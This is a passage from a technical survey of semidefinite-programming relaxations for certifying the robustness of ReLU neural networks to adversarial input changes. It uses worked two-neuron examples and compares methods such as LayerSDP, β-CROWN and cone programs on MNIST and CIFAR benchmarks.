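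When the bound is loose, the differences P[ab] − P[a]P[b] show where the looseness comes from. They form a matrix that resembles a covariance matrix and is zero for a real state. In the two-neuron example, its diagonal entries are 0 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 0.25 for each hidden neuron, so most of the looseness comes from x₂.

### When one hidden layer is exact

Zhang analyses a variant of the attack problem in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a target ẑ. The usual attack problem, in which the output must lie in a half-space where the rival class scores higher, is the limiting case as ρ goes to infinity, because a half-space is a ball of infinite radius.

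For one neuron, the problem is to minimise |x − x̂| subject to |ReLU(x) − ẑ| ≤ ρ. In the lifted program, x and z become vectors, and z lies in the ball that has x as a diameter. Zhang first fixes x and finds the z nearest to ẑe, where e is the unit vector representing 1. This distance is at most ρ only if x lies on or beyond one sheet of a hyperboloid, whose tip, (ẑ − ρ)e, corresponds to the solution to the original problem. Zhang then finds the permitted x nearest to x̂e. If this x is the tip, all the vectors lie on one line and the bound is exact. If x̂ is far enough below zero, a point on the side of the hyperboloid is nearer than the tip, and the bound is loose.

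Under Zhang's condition, the bound for ẑ = 1 and x̂ = −3 is loose exactly when 1/4 ≤ ρ < 1.

- With ρ = 0.2, the input has to rise to 0.8. The program returns the exact distance, 3.8.
- With ρ = 0.5, the true distance is 3.5, but the program returns 3.354. Its matrix contains P[x] = 0, P[x²] = 2.25 and P[z] = 0.6, so it pairs an input of 0 with an output of 0.6.
- With ρ = 1 or more, x̂ already meets the target and both distances are 0.

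For a whole layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if x̂ already meets the target, or if ρ is small and Wx̂ is not too far from ẑ. The second case requires every target output to be positive. It also requires WWᵀ to be invertible, which excludes layers with more neurons than inputs.

The theorem doesn't cover Zhang's experiments on MNIST, since the first layers of both test networks have more neurons than inputs. For a convolutional network, the success rate on the rank test reached 100% when only the first layer was included but was 0% with two or more layers. The solver for this network searches locally and isn't guaranteed to find a rank-one solution, although Zhang reports that in practice it always did when the relaxation was tight.

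The bound on a margin can still be loose for a network with one hidden layer, as it is for the two-neuron network.

### Why depth loosens the bound

ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), and Zhang uses this to isolate the effect of depth. With ẑ = 1, x̂ = −3 and ρ = 0.2, the program gives the exact distance, 3.8, for one ReLU, but 2.79 when the redundant second ReLU is added.

The loss comes from the shape of the region that the first neuron's output vector z must reach. If z makes an angle θ with e, the smallest change to the input is |z| + 3 cos θ, so tilting z away from e lowers the second term. In the one-layer program, z must lie in a ball around e, which allows little tilt. In the two-layer program, z only has to pass the hyperboloid, so it can tilt until cos θ is 0.37 while |z| grows from 0.8 to 1.70.

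Zhang's program does not limit the squares of hidden neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues do limit them, which would cap |z| and so recover part of the loss. This fits their finding that their program certified few MNIST inputs without these limits. A bound can still be useful when the rank is higher, since their program certified most inputs on their network with three hidden layers.

### Exactness over boxes and balls

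Azuma and colleagues study when the bounds used in certification, where the input ranges over a given set, are exact. For a single neuron, their condition reduces to the midpoint of the pre-activation range being nonnegative.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. Over a range [l, u], the plain program allows outputs up to (v + √((l + u)v − lu))/2. On [−3, −1] the ReLU always outputs 0, yet at v = −1.75 the formula allows 0.125. The midpoint condition is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to maximise the output. The slope of the formula at v = u is (3u + l)/(4u), so for positive u the maximum is exact whenever l ≥ −3u. On [−4, 1], where this fails, the program allows 1.04 instead of 1.

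For a layer whose inputs lie in a box, Azuma and colleagues prove exactness only for diagonal weight matrices. Each neuron then has its own input, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each neuron. The two-neuron network shows that mixing inputs can break exactness, since both of its pre-activation ranges have midpoint 0.

Replacing the box with the unit ℓ2 ball makes that bound exact. The ball constraint gives P[x₁²] + P[x₂²] ≤ 1, so the squared lengths of the vectors v₁ and v₂ add up to at most 2 instead of 4. The bound P[x₁] + (|v₁| + |v₂|)/2 is then at most 1 + 1 = 2, which is the true maximum.

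Azuma and colleagues state that the relaxation is exact for a single layer and any ellipsoid of inputs. With only the plain constraints, this fails for the interval [−3, −1], which is a one-dimensional ellipsoid. Adding the equality z = 0 for neurons that are always off removes this particular error.

### Adding the triangle

For a single neuron, the semidefinite program can be looser than the triangle. With the range [−1, 3] and v = 1, the true output is 1, but the triangle allows outputs up to 1.5 and the semidefinite program allows outputs up to (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618.

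Both relaxations give the correct maximum of z over this range, 3, but a margin combines many neurons and may reach its minimum in the middle of a range. For example, the true maximum of z − 0.75v is 0.75. The triangle gives this value exactly, while the semidefinite program gives 0.875, at v = 0.5.

The remedy is to add the triangle's upper edge to the program:

P[z] ≤ u(P[v] − l)/(u − l).

This triangle cut is linear in the entries of P and adds one constraint per unstable neuron. With all of these cuts, the semidefinite bound is never looser than the triangle bound. The cuts do not help in the two-neuron example, because the optimal matrix has P[z₁] = 1.207, which is already below the 1.5 that the triangle's edge allows.

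Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023), in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, compare the original program with LayerSDP, an earlier method that adds triangle cuts and splits the matrix by layers. They cite a proof that splitting alone does not change the bound. On one MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the original program certified 52 of 100 images and LayerSDP certified 75.

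### Multiplying inequalities

Multiplying two linear inequalities that the network satisfies gives a quadratic one, which the lifted program can include. Optimisation researchers call this the reformulation-linearisation technique and call the resulting inequalities product cuts. The coupling constraint for two ReLUs is the sum of two such cuts.

Write d₁ = z₁ − v₁ and d₂ = z₂ − v₂ for the amounts by which the two ReLUs raise their inputs. Both are nonnegative, so d₁d₂ ≥ 0. In the optimal matrix of the two-neuron example, the value of this product is

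P[z₁z₂] − P[z₁v₂] − P[v₁z₂] + P[v₁v₂] = 1.207 − 0.707 − 0.707 + 0 = −0.207.

The cut therefore excludes that matrix. The new bound follows from an identity that holds for this network, because zᵢdᵢ = 0:

3x₁² + x₂² = ¾(z₁ + z₂)² + ¼(z₁ − z₂ + 2d₁ − 2d₂)² + 3d₁d₂.

The left side is at most 4 on the box, and the last two terms on the right are nonnegative. So (z₁ + z₂)² ≤ 16/3, and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 4/√3 ≈ 2.309.

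Products with the box constraints help more here. Adding d₁(1 + x₂) ≥ 0 and d₂(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 to the plain program lowers the bound to √10 − 1 ≈ 2.162. A slightly looser bound of 2.163 can be checked by hand, using the weights 0.79 on 1 − x₁², 0.107 on 1 − x₂², 1 on each new cut and −1.58 on the equality z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = 0. This bound certifies the classifier with c = 2.2, which the plain program left undecided.

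| Relaxation | Bound on z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 |
| Triangle | 3 |
| Plain semidefinite program | 2.414 |
| With d₁d₂ ≥ 0 | 2.309 |
| With the two box products | 2.162 |
| True maximum | 2 |

Product cuts made from two different inequalities tighten the bound in the example. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) concludes that product cuts only add computing time, but its proof covers only the product of a neuron's inequality with itself, (zᵢ − vᵢ)² ≥ 0, which P ⪰ 0 already implies.

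The difficulty is the number of products. A layer of 100 unstable neurons has 300 linear inequalities from its triangles, which give 44,850 pairwise products. Lan, Lomuscio and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, add the cuts in stages. They report that the share of certified cases rose from 35% to 70% on MNIST networks with about 1,000 neurons, and from 0% to 82% on networks with about 10,000.

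### The completely positive view

In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) prove that their exact formulation, which requires P to be completely positive, no longer describes the network correctly if any one of its constraints is removed.

Optimising over completely positive matrices is intractable, so a common substitute requires only that P ⪰ 0 and that P has no negative entries. If the rows of P stand for nonnegative quantities such as zᵢ and dᵢ, the second condition is the same as the product cuts zᵢzⱼ ≥ 0, zᵢdⱼ ≥ 0 and dᵢdⱼ ≥ 0. In the example, the plain program reaches 2.414 by making d₁d₂ negative, which the last of these cuts forbids.

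The substitute is weaker than complete positivity. The matrix that attains 2.162 has no negative products among z₁, z₂, d₁ and d₂, but it does not describe any mixture of real network states.

### Non-convex cuts

Ma and Sojoudi trace the gap to a condition the relaxation leaves out. For a real state, the lifted square of any quantity t equals the square of its value, P[t²] = P[t]². The program enforces only P[t²] ≥ P[t]². The reverse inequality is not convex, so a convex program cannot include it directly.

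If t lies between l and u, the straight-line limit that Raghunathan and colleagues place on the squares of hidden neurons gives a weaker but convex version:

P[t²] ≤ (l + u)P[t] − lu.

For x₂ on [−1, 1], this is P[x₂²] ≤ 1, the constraint already in the program. Splitting the range at 0 gives P[x₂²] ≤ P[x₂] on [0, 1] and P[x₂²] ≤ −P[x₂] on [−1, 0]. Solving the two-neuron program on either half gives a bound of about 2.19, which also certifies the classifier with c = 2.2.

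Ma and Sojoudi avoid solving a separate program for every piece. They use a linear program to search for a single inequality that holds on all the pieces and that the current solution violates. If one exists, they add it and solve again. The choice of t matters, so they take directions in which P[t²] exceeds P[t]² by the most. These are eigenvectors of the difference matrix described earlier. (The preprint writes that matrix with the opposite sign and asks for its positive eigenvalues, but with that sign there are none.)

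The bound never gets worse from one round to the next, and it converges to the true value as the numbers of pieces and rounds grow without limit. The method takes a lot of computation because each direction needs two further semidefinite programs to find l and u. Ma and Sojoudi tested the method on networks for Iris, a small data set of flower measurements. With five hidden layers, the plain program already certified every input, so there was no room for improvement.

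### Branching on the semidefinite program

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio branch on the pieces instead. They use the fact that the matrix of each ReLU equality has at most one negative eigenvalue. For z₁² − z₁(x₁ + x₂) = 0, the eigenvalues are 1.366, 0 and −0.366. In the positive direction, P[t²] ≥ P[t]² is needed to carry the lifted constraint back to the real values. Only the negative direction can let in false solutions, so tightening the program there is enough.

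The method adds the straight-line limit on P[t²] along each negative direction. If the bound is still not positive, the method finds the direction with the largest violation, splits the range of t along that direction in half and solves a program for each half. It then continues with the half that has the lowest bound. Given unlimited time, the bound converges to the true smallest margin.

The table gives the number of images certified out of the first 100 in each test set. An m × n network has m − 1 hidden layers of n neurons. β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branching. The second column gives the number of images that an attack failed to get misclassified, so no sound method could certify more.

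| Network | Survived attack | Triangle | Plain SDP | LayerSDP | SDP with branching | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack training | 94 | 7 | 82 | 91 | 92 | 88 |
| MNIST, linear-relaxation training | 80 | 78 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| MNIST, gradient-bound training | 84 | 6 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 76 |
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 91 | 0 | 52 | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 86 | 1 | 22 | 35 | 47 | 69 |
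| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 96 | 3 | 76 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 20 | 20 | 0 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 17 |

On two of the networks, LayerSDP certified every image that the attack failed to break, so no tighter relaxation could certify more. Triangle cuts account for most of the improvement over the plain program. The new cuts and branching together added at most 12 certified images, and the table does not separate their effects.

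The semidefinite methods fell furthest behind on the deepest network, 9 × 100, which agrees with Zhang's analysis. On that network, β-CROWN certified 22 more images than the branching semidefinite method.

On the 6 × 100 network, LayerSDP took 1,034 seconds per image and the branching method 1,379. β-CROWN took 238 seconds using a graphics processor, and the triangle's linear program took 2.8. The plain semidefinite program took 6,760 seconds despite having fewer constraints, because it does not split the matrix by layers.

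### One neuron at a time, or several

The convex relaxation barrier, which Salman and colleagues named in 2019, limits every method that relaxes each neuron separately. In the two-neuron network, any convex region that contains a neuron's ReLU graph also contains the neuron's whole triangle, so no such method can improve on the triangle's bound of 3. Tightening the ranges cannot improve the bound either, because [−2, 2] is already the exact range of both pre-activations.

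Multi-neuron linear relaxations can give tighter bounds. For a single hidden layer, the smallest convex region containing all the combinations of inputs and outputs that can actually occur gives an exact bound, because a linear function over that region reaches its maximum at one of those combinations. Describing the region may take a very large number of inequalities, so practical methods treat small groups of neurons. PRIMA, one such method, certified 51% of 1,000 images on the 6 × 100 network and 42.8% on the 9 × 100 network. The triangle relaxation certified 0 of 100 images on the first network and 1 of 100 on the second.

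Even the smallest convex region for each layer can still give a loose bound in deeper networks. Let z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. At least one of them is always 0, so their minimum is always 0. A second layer can compute this minimum as z₁ − ReLU(z₁ − z₂). The convex region for the first layer contains the point z₁ = z₂ = ½, the average of the layer's outputs at x = 1 and x = −1. The relaxation therefore allows this minimum to be ½, even if it describes the second layer exactly.

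*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that this limit is general. Even describing any fixed number of neurons and layers as tightly as possible does not give exact bounds on every ReLU network. Splitting the inputs can remove the gap. In the example, splitting the range of x at 0 makes both neurons stable on each half, so the bound becomes exact.

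### Why the intermediate bounds matter

All of these methods use ranges for the hidden neurons. The ranges determine the height of the triangle, the limits on squares, the available product cuts and the straight lines used in branching. A neuron with v = 1 has a true output of 1, but the largest output each relaxation allows depends strongly on the range.

| Range of v | Triangle | Plain semidefinite program |
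|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 2] | 1.2 | 1.29 |
| [−1, 3] | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| [−2, 6] | 2.25 | 2.5 |

Raghunathan and colleagues computed their ranges with interval arithmetic, but Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio took theirs from VeriNet, a verifier that carries linear expressions through the network and so tracks some of the dependence between neurons.

A semidefinite program could compute tighter ranges, but it would have to be solved twice per neuron, once for each end of the range. For the 6 × 100 network, with 500 hidden neurons, that means solving 1,000 semidefinite programs before starting to certify a single image. It takes less computation to find all the ranges by bound propagation and use the semidefinite program only for the final margin.

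## Solving the program for larger networks

In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per input for a network with 350 hidden neurons. They used an interior-point solver, which moves through the inside of the feasible set towards the optimum and solves a large system of linear equations at each step. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues state that such solvers generally need O(n⁶) time and O(n⁴) memory for n neurons. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16.

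These figures are a worst case. According to Lan and colleagues, one step takes O(n³m + n²m² + m³) time and O(n² + m²) memory for an n × n matrix with m equality constraints. If m grows like n², time grows like n⁶ and memory like n⁴. The plain program has only a few constraints per neuron, so m grows like n and a step takes about n⁴ operations.

A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons has a lifted matrix of side 1 + 784 + 500 + 500 = 1,785, with 1,594,005 distinct entries. The 6 × 200 MNIST network from the previous section also has 1,000 hidden neurons, so its matrix is the same size. Lan and colleagues solved the plain program on that network in 25,850 seconds (about seven hours) per image.

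### Splitting the matrix by layers

The plain program's constraints use only products of neurons in the same layer or in consecutive layers. In the example network, none of them uses the 392,000 products of an input with a second-layer neuron. These products matter only because the whole matrix must be positive semidefinite.

In 2021, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues removed these products in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*. Their method, LayerSDP, replaces the large matrix with one smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers. For the example network, the two smaller matrices have side lengths 1 + 784 + 500 = 1,285 and 1 + 500 + 500 = 1,001.

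The split loses nothing, as a 3 × 3 example illustrates. The matrix has 1s on the diagonal, 0.8 in entry (1, 2), 0.6 in entry (2, 3) and a blank in entry (1, 3). Its two complete 2 × 2 blocks are positive semidefinite. Filling the blank with 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 gives a determinant of 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304, and the whole matrix is positive semidefinite. A theorem on matrix completion guarantees that such a filling exists whenever the pattern of known entries is chordal, meaning that in the graph of the pattern, every loop of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that aren't adjacent in the loop. The layers of a plain feedforward network form a chain, which meets this condition because it has no loops.

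The two blocks must match on the layer they share. In the example network, this takes 125,750 equality constraints, one for each value, square and product in the first hidden layer. Lan and colleagues' formula shows that this many constraints can cancel the gain from smaller blocks. A solver that stores its m × m system in full would need about 135 gigabytes, compared with less than 0.2 gigabytes for the single-matrix program.

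Batten and colleagues therefore also propose a version in which the blocks agree only on the 500 neuron values. This can loosen the bound, but it is never looser than the triangle relaxation's. Lan and colleagues' timings for LayerSDP may refer to this version, because the number of constraints they report grows in proportion to the layer width, which fits it.

LayerSDP also deletes neurons that are always inactive. The triangle cuts force their outputs to zero, so deleting them does not change the bound. If 200 neurons in each layer of the example network were inactive, the sides would fall to 1,085 and 601.

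The table gives Lan and colleagues' times in seconds per image. β-CROWN used a graphics processor, and the other two did not.

| Network | Single matrix | LayerSDP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack training | 12,079 | 2,036 | 8 |
| MNIST, linear-relaxation training | 50,733 | 260 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, gradient-bound training | 43,156 | 6,643 | 65 |
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 6,760 | 1,034 | 238 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 2,148 | 446 | 461 |
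| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 25,850 | 3,180 | 190 |

LayerSDP was five to eight times as fast as the single-matrix program on five of the networks and 195 times as fast on the sixth. The sixth network has few unstable neurons, so deleting inactive neurons probably explains much of the difference. Later semidefinite methods are tighter than LayerSDP because they add product cuts or branching to it.

The split rules out constraints that need the deleted products, including Fazlyab and colleagues' coupling between layers. Coupling a first-layer neuron to a second-layer one multiplies the second neuron's output by the first one's pre-activation. That pre-activation is a weighted sum of inputs, so these constraints need the 392,000 products that the split deleted. Skip connections also break the chain, as the section on residual connections explains.

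### Valid bounds from imperfect multipliers

A solver that stops early may return multipliers that do not quite satisfy the semidefinite condition, but a small correction to them gives a valid bound.

In the two-neuron example, DeepSDP's proof of z₁ + z₂ ≤ U needs a matrix M with no positive eigenvalue. Suppose that M has a small positive eigenvalue μ after all, and no larger one. For the vector s = (x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, 1) of any true state, sᵀMs is at most μ‖s‖². Half of sᵀMs is at least z₁ + z₂ − U, so

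z₁ + z₂ ≤ U + μ‖s‖²/2.

The ReLU never increases the size of its input, so z₁² + z₂² ≤ v₁² + v₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 4. Adding x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2 and the final 1 gives ‖s‖² ≤ 7.

We can apply the correction to the rounded multipliers from the section on building the program, λ = 0.7, γ₁ = 0.85 and γ₂ = 0.35, with U = 2.4. This U is too small, since no multipliers can prove a bound below 2.414. The largest eigenvalue of M is 0.0058, so the corrected bound is 2.4 + 3.5 × 0.0058 ≈ 2.420. This bound is valid and still certifies the classifier with c = 2.5.

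The correction replaces the hardest constraint in the search, that M be semidefinite, with a penalty on the eigenvalue. The only remaining constraints are the sign conditions on the multipliers.

### First-order solving

Dathathri and colleagues search for good multipliers with a first-order method, which uses slopes but never solves a large linear system. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Form the weighted sum of the objective and constraints for the current multipliers.
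2. Estimate the extreme eigenvalue of its matrix, and the corresponding eigenvector, by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix.
3. Use that eigenvector to find a direction in which changing the multipliers improves the bound.
4. Take a step in that direction and set any negative inequality multipliers to zero.

The method never has to store the matrix. Its off-diagonal blocks contain the weights between consecutive layers, so multiplying it by a vector means applying each layer's weights in a forward pass and their transposes in a backward pass. Training uses the same operations, and graphics processors do them quickly. Each iteration takes a fixed number of these passes, and memory grows like n instead of n⁴. Convolutional layers need no special treatment, because the method only has to apply them.

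In 2020, this made it possible to compute semidefinite bounds for convolutional networks that had not been trained for certification. For an MNIST network trained against adversarial attacks, with ε = 0.1, verified accuracy rose from 1% with linear relaxations to 88% with semidefinite ones. For a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture and ε = 2/255, it rose from 6% to 40%.

The method is less precise because first-order methods approach the optimum slowly, and an input with a small margin may need a more accurate bound than they reach in the available time. In Lan and colleagues' comparison, the first-order solver certified 84, 78 and 64 of 100 images on the first three networks in the table, while LayerSDP certified 91, 80 and 84. The first-order solver took an estimated 17,000 to 23,000 seconds per image and certified no images on the three deeper MNIST networks. LayerSDP had therefore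 outperformed it on small fully connected networks within a year.

### Low-rank factorisation

In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2022) assume that a good solution P has low rank. A positive semidefinite matrix of rank r equals UUᵀ for some matrix U with r columns, so they search over the smaller matrix U instead of P. Because P = UUᵀ, it is automatically positive semidefinite.

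The optimal matrix of the two-neuron example has rank two, and its factor U has these rows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| z₁ | 1.207 | 0.5 |
| z₂ | 1.207 | −0.5 |

The dot product of the rows for z₁ and z₂ is 1.457 − 0.25 = 1.207, which matches the entry in the full matrix. For the network with two layers of 500 neurons, a factor of rank 10 has 17,841 free numbers, about 90 times fewer than the full matrix.

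With r = 1 the factored problem is the original problem, whose maximum in the example is 2, and with r = 2 its maximum already reaches the semidefinite program's 2.414. The factored problem isn't convex, so a local search can stop below the maximum, and the value it finds is not a bound. Chiu and Zhang instead compute a bound from the multipliers that a standard nonlinear solver returns with its solution, correcting them with the smallest eigenvalue as described above. This bound is valid even if the search fails.

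They also prove that the multipliers certify a global optimum and, at any other local optimum, give a direction that improves the solution once its rank is increased. The proof assumes that the search does not stop at a point where a ReLU's input and output are both zero.

Chiu and Zhang tested the method, with a rank of at most 10, on networks that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate the convex relaxation barrier. On one attack-trained network with ℓ2 perturbations, an attack left 77.4% of inputs correctly classified. The low-rank method certified 76.2%, α,β-CROWN 67.2% and the linear relaxation 20.9%. Chiu and Zhang report running times comparable to those of the best possible linear relaxation. The α,β-CROWN figure is from 2022 and depends on a time limit, so it is weak evidence about the current version. For ℓ2 balls, SDP-CROWN has since applied semidefinite bounds to much larger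 networks, as the next section explains.

### One program for all rival classes

All of these methods solve a separate program for each rival class, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs up to 999 programs per input. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them into one by letting the optimiser choose the rival. Each rival class j gets a variable βⱼ that is either 0 or 1, and the variables add up to 1. The objective to minimise is

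score of the correct class − Σⱼ βⱼ × (score of class j).

If the smallest margins against three rivals are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, the best choice is β = (0, 1, 0) and the minimum is 0.1. Boyer and colleagues prove that the minimum of the exact problem equals the smallest minimum among the separate problems. A positive lower bound on this minimum therefore certifies the input against every rival.

The relaxation adds the β variables to the last layer block. Lifting makes the condition βⱼ² = βⱼ linear and turns the products of βⱼ with the last hidden layer into matrix entries.

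| | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Programs per input, one per rival | 9 | 999 |
| Sides of their blocks | 1,285 and 1,001 | 1,285 and 1,001 |
| Programs per input, all rivals together | 1 | 1 |
| Sides of its blocks | 1,285 and 1,010 | 1,285 and 2,000 |

With 1,000 classes, the last block is larger than the ordinary program's undivided matrix, which has side 1,785. Boyer and colleagues can shrink the block by dropping any rival class whose highest possible score is no greater than another rival's lowest possible score. How much the block shrinks depends on how tight the score ranges are.

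The relaxed program also allows fractional choices, such as half of one rival and half of another, so its bound can be looser than those of the separate programs. Boyer and colleagues add cuts to tighten it. One set requires the chosen rival to have the highest score among the rivals. Another set, the McCormick inequalities, comes from multiplying range limits, like the product cuts in the previous section. If z lies between l and u and β lies between 0 and 1, then β(z − l), β(u − z), (1 − β)(z − l) and (1 − β)(u − z) are all nonnegative. The last of these gives βz ≥ z − u(1 − β). For the class scores, the preprint has βz ≥ z − u(β − 1) instead, which at β = 0 would force z ≤ −u and exclude real network states.

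### Removing stable neurons

Boyer and colleagues also remove neurons that are always active, except in the last hidden layer. Such a neuron's output equals its pre-activation, so a weighted sum of the previous layer can replace it. Suppose each layer of the example network has 200 inactive, 200 active and 100 unstable neurons. Removing the inactive ones leaves blocks of side 1,085 and 601, and removing the active ones from the first layer reduces these to 885 and 401.

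Unlike removing inactive neurons, this substitution can loosen the bound. Replacing a first-layer neuron in the equality for a second-layer ReLU creates products of inputs and second-layer outputs. The layer blocks do not contain these products, so Boyer and colleagues bound them with McCormick inequalities. For example, if an input x lies in [−1, 1] and an output z lies in [0, 2], the inequalities allow any product from −1 to 1 at x = 0 and z = 1, although the true product is 0.

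In tests, removing active neurons cut the solving time of the all-class program by more than 60% when active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by at least 3 to 2. The bound also loosened less when more neurons were stable.

The next table compares the complete method with two that solve one program per rival. The second adds 10% of the available product cuts to the layer blocks, following Lan and colleagues' 2022 method. Each cell gives the number of images certified, out of those correctly classified, and the mean seconds per image.

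| Network | All rivals together | LayerSDP | With product cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 100, ε = 0.026 | 25/96, 5,896 s | 41/96, 559 s | 41/96, 3,699 s |
| MNIST, 9 × 200, ε = 0.015 | 71/100, 5,054 s | 56/100, 906 s | 56/100, 12,184 s |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.001 | 121/139, 2,091 s | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image |

With 100 classes, the combined program took 35 minutes per image, while LayerSDP took 20 hours on the one image tried. With ten classes, LayerSDP was 6 to 11 times as fast as the combined program, even though it solved nine programs instead of one. This was partly because the combined program had far more product cuts.

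The certified counts do not isolate the effect of combining the rivals. On the 9 × 200 network, the combined program used 60% of the product cuts, and Boyer and colleagues attribute part of its lead to the extra cuts. On the 9 × 100 network, it used all the cuts and still certified 16 fewer images than LayerSDP, so the combined formulation or the removal of active neurons must have loosened the bound. The CIFAR-100 network classified 139 of 1,000 images correctly, so its verified accuracy over all 1,000 is 12.1%.

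In another test, Boyer and colleagues trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and 67 classes from three merged data sets. As the number of classes grew, the combined program took about the same time to solve, while the time for separate programs rose steeply. They did not test 1,000 classes, where the last block would be much larger.

### Keeping only selected products

The methods so far keep or approximate at least one large semidefinite matrix. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) removes it. The method starts from the triangle relaxation, adds a few chosen products, and requires only certain 2 × 2 blocks to be positive semidefinite. For a block with rows (a, b) and (b, d), this means a ≥ 0, d ≥ 0 and b² ≤ ad. These conditions form a second-order cone constraint, and solvers handle many small constraints of this kind much faster than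 one large semidefinite matrix.

Checking only the 2 × 2 blocks gives a weaker relaxation. A 3 × 3 matrix M with 1s on the diagonal and −0.9 everywhere else passes every check, since (−0.9)² = 0.81 ≤ 1. But for t = (1, 1, 1), tᵀMt is the sum of the entries, 3 − 5.4 = −2.4, so M is not positive semidefinite.

The two-neuron example shows how much of the semidefinite improvement survives. The first ReLU satisfies z₁² = x₁z₁ + x₂z₁. Since x₁ ≤ 1, the first product is at most z₁. Since (1 + x₂)(2 − z₁) ≥ 0, the second is at most 2 + 2x₂ − z₁. Adding them gives z₁² ≤ 2 + 2x₂, and the same steps give z₂² ≤ 2 − 2x₂. Hence z₁² + z₂² ≤ 4 and

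z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2√2 ≈ 2.828.

This is the best bound the cone program can give here, even with every product included. It lies between the triangle relaxation's bound of 3 and the semidefinite program's 2.414.

On real networks, Maleki and colleagues keep at most 32 products per hidden layer. They choose these products separately for each input and rival class, favouring neurons with a wide pre-activation range and a large estimated influence on the margin. The example network then has at most 64 products, plus a square for each input and neuron, instead of 1.6 million matrix entries. Interval limits replace the omitted products. A first-layer neuron's equality contains 784 products, so for most neurons these limits are wide and the cone program improves little on the triangle relaxation.

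Maleki and colleagues compared the cone program with α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks trained for certification, using 300 MNIST images and 200 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of images certified in five of their settings.

| Data and training bound | ε | Cone program | α,β-CROWN | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, interval | 0.1 | 88.33 | 87.33 | 88.67 |
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter's | 0.1 | 69.67 | 70.00 | 72.33 |
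| MNIST, Wong and Kolter's | 0.3 | 51.00 | 48.33 | 51.33 |
| MNIST, interval and linear | 0.15 | 8.00 | Out of memory | 32.00 |
| CIFAR-10, interval and linear | 2/255 | 39.50 | 39.50 | 39.50 |

The largest difference between the two tools, 2.67 percentage points, is eight images. α,β-CROWN also ran on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory and had 120 seconds per property, while Ladner and colleagues allowed it 1,000 seconds per image. More memory or time might reverse these small differences. The cone program took about as long as α,β-CROWN on MNIST, at 43 seconds per image, and 2.5 times as long on CIFAR-10.

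The cone program's gain over the triangle relaxation is much clearer. On a small convolutional MNIST network with ε = 0.01, the triangle relaxation certified no images and the cone program certified 86.67%. On a similar CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.001, the certified share rose from 2% to 41.02%. Both radii are small, however, and the cone program falls well short of the semidefinite program at larger radii.

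### Cheap verifiers first

If several verifiers are sound, an input is certified as soon as any one of them succeeds. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, use this to avoid solving the semidefinite program for easy inputs. Their cascade runs the linear program on every input and the semidefinite program only on those that remain. It certifies every input that either program certifies alone, and the average time per input is

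T₁ + (1 − p)T₂,

where T₁ and T₂ are the average times of the two programs and p is the share that the first certifies.

On an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, the semidefinite program took an average of 329 minutes per input and certified 88% of inputs. The linear program certified 42%, leaving 58% for the semidefinite program in the cascade. Maleki and Adibi report 190.8 minutes for the cascade, which is exactly 58% of the semidefinite program's average time. This suggests that they calculated the figure from the formula instead of timing the cascade. The formula assumes that the remaining inputs take an average amount of time, which may not hold for the harder ones.

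The saving depends heavily on how many inputs the first stage certifies. In Maleki and colleagues' later test on the same network and radius, the linear program certified 12.31% of inputs instead of 42%, so the same two-stage cascade would cut the time by only about 12%. Neither paper explains the difference.

A cascade can also work on each rival class separately. In one of Maleki and Adibi's examples, a semidefinite program with fewer constraints gave positive margin bounds against eight of the nine rivals and −0.036 against the ninth. The full program raised the ninth bound to 0.179. A cascade over rivals would solve only one full program here, instead of the nine that a cascade over whole inputs would solve.

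Maleki and colleagues' October paper applies this idea in three stages: the linear program, the cone program and the semidefinite program. The cascade stops as soon as the last stage fails on any rival, leaving the input undecided. The table gives the results on the same MNIST network with ε = 0.1.

| Method | Certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 12.31% | Not reported |
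| Cone program | 52.31% | 0.31 |
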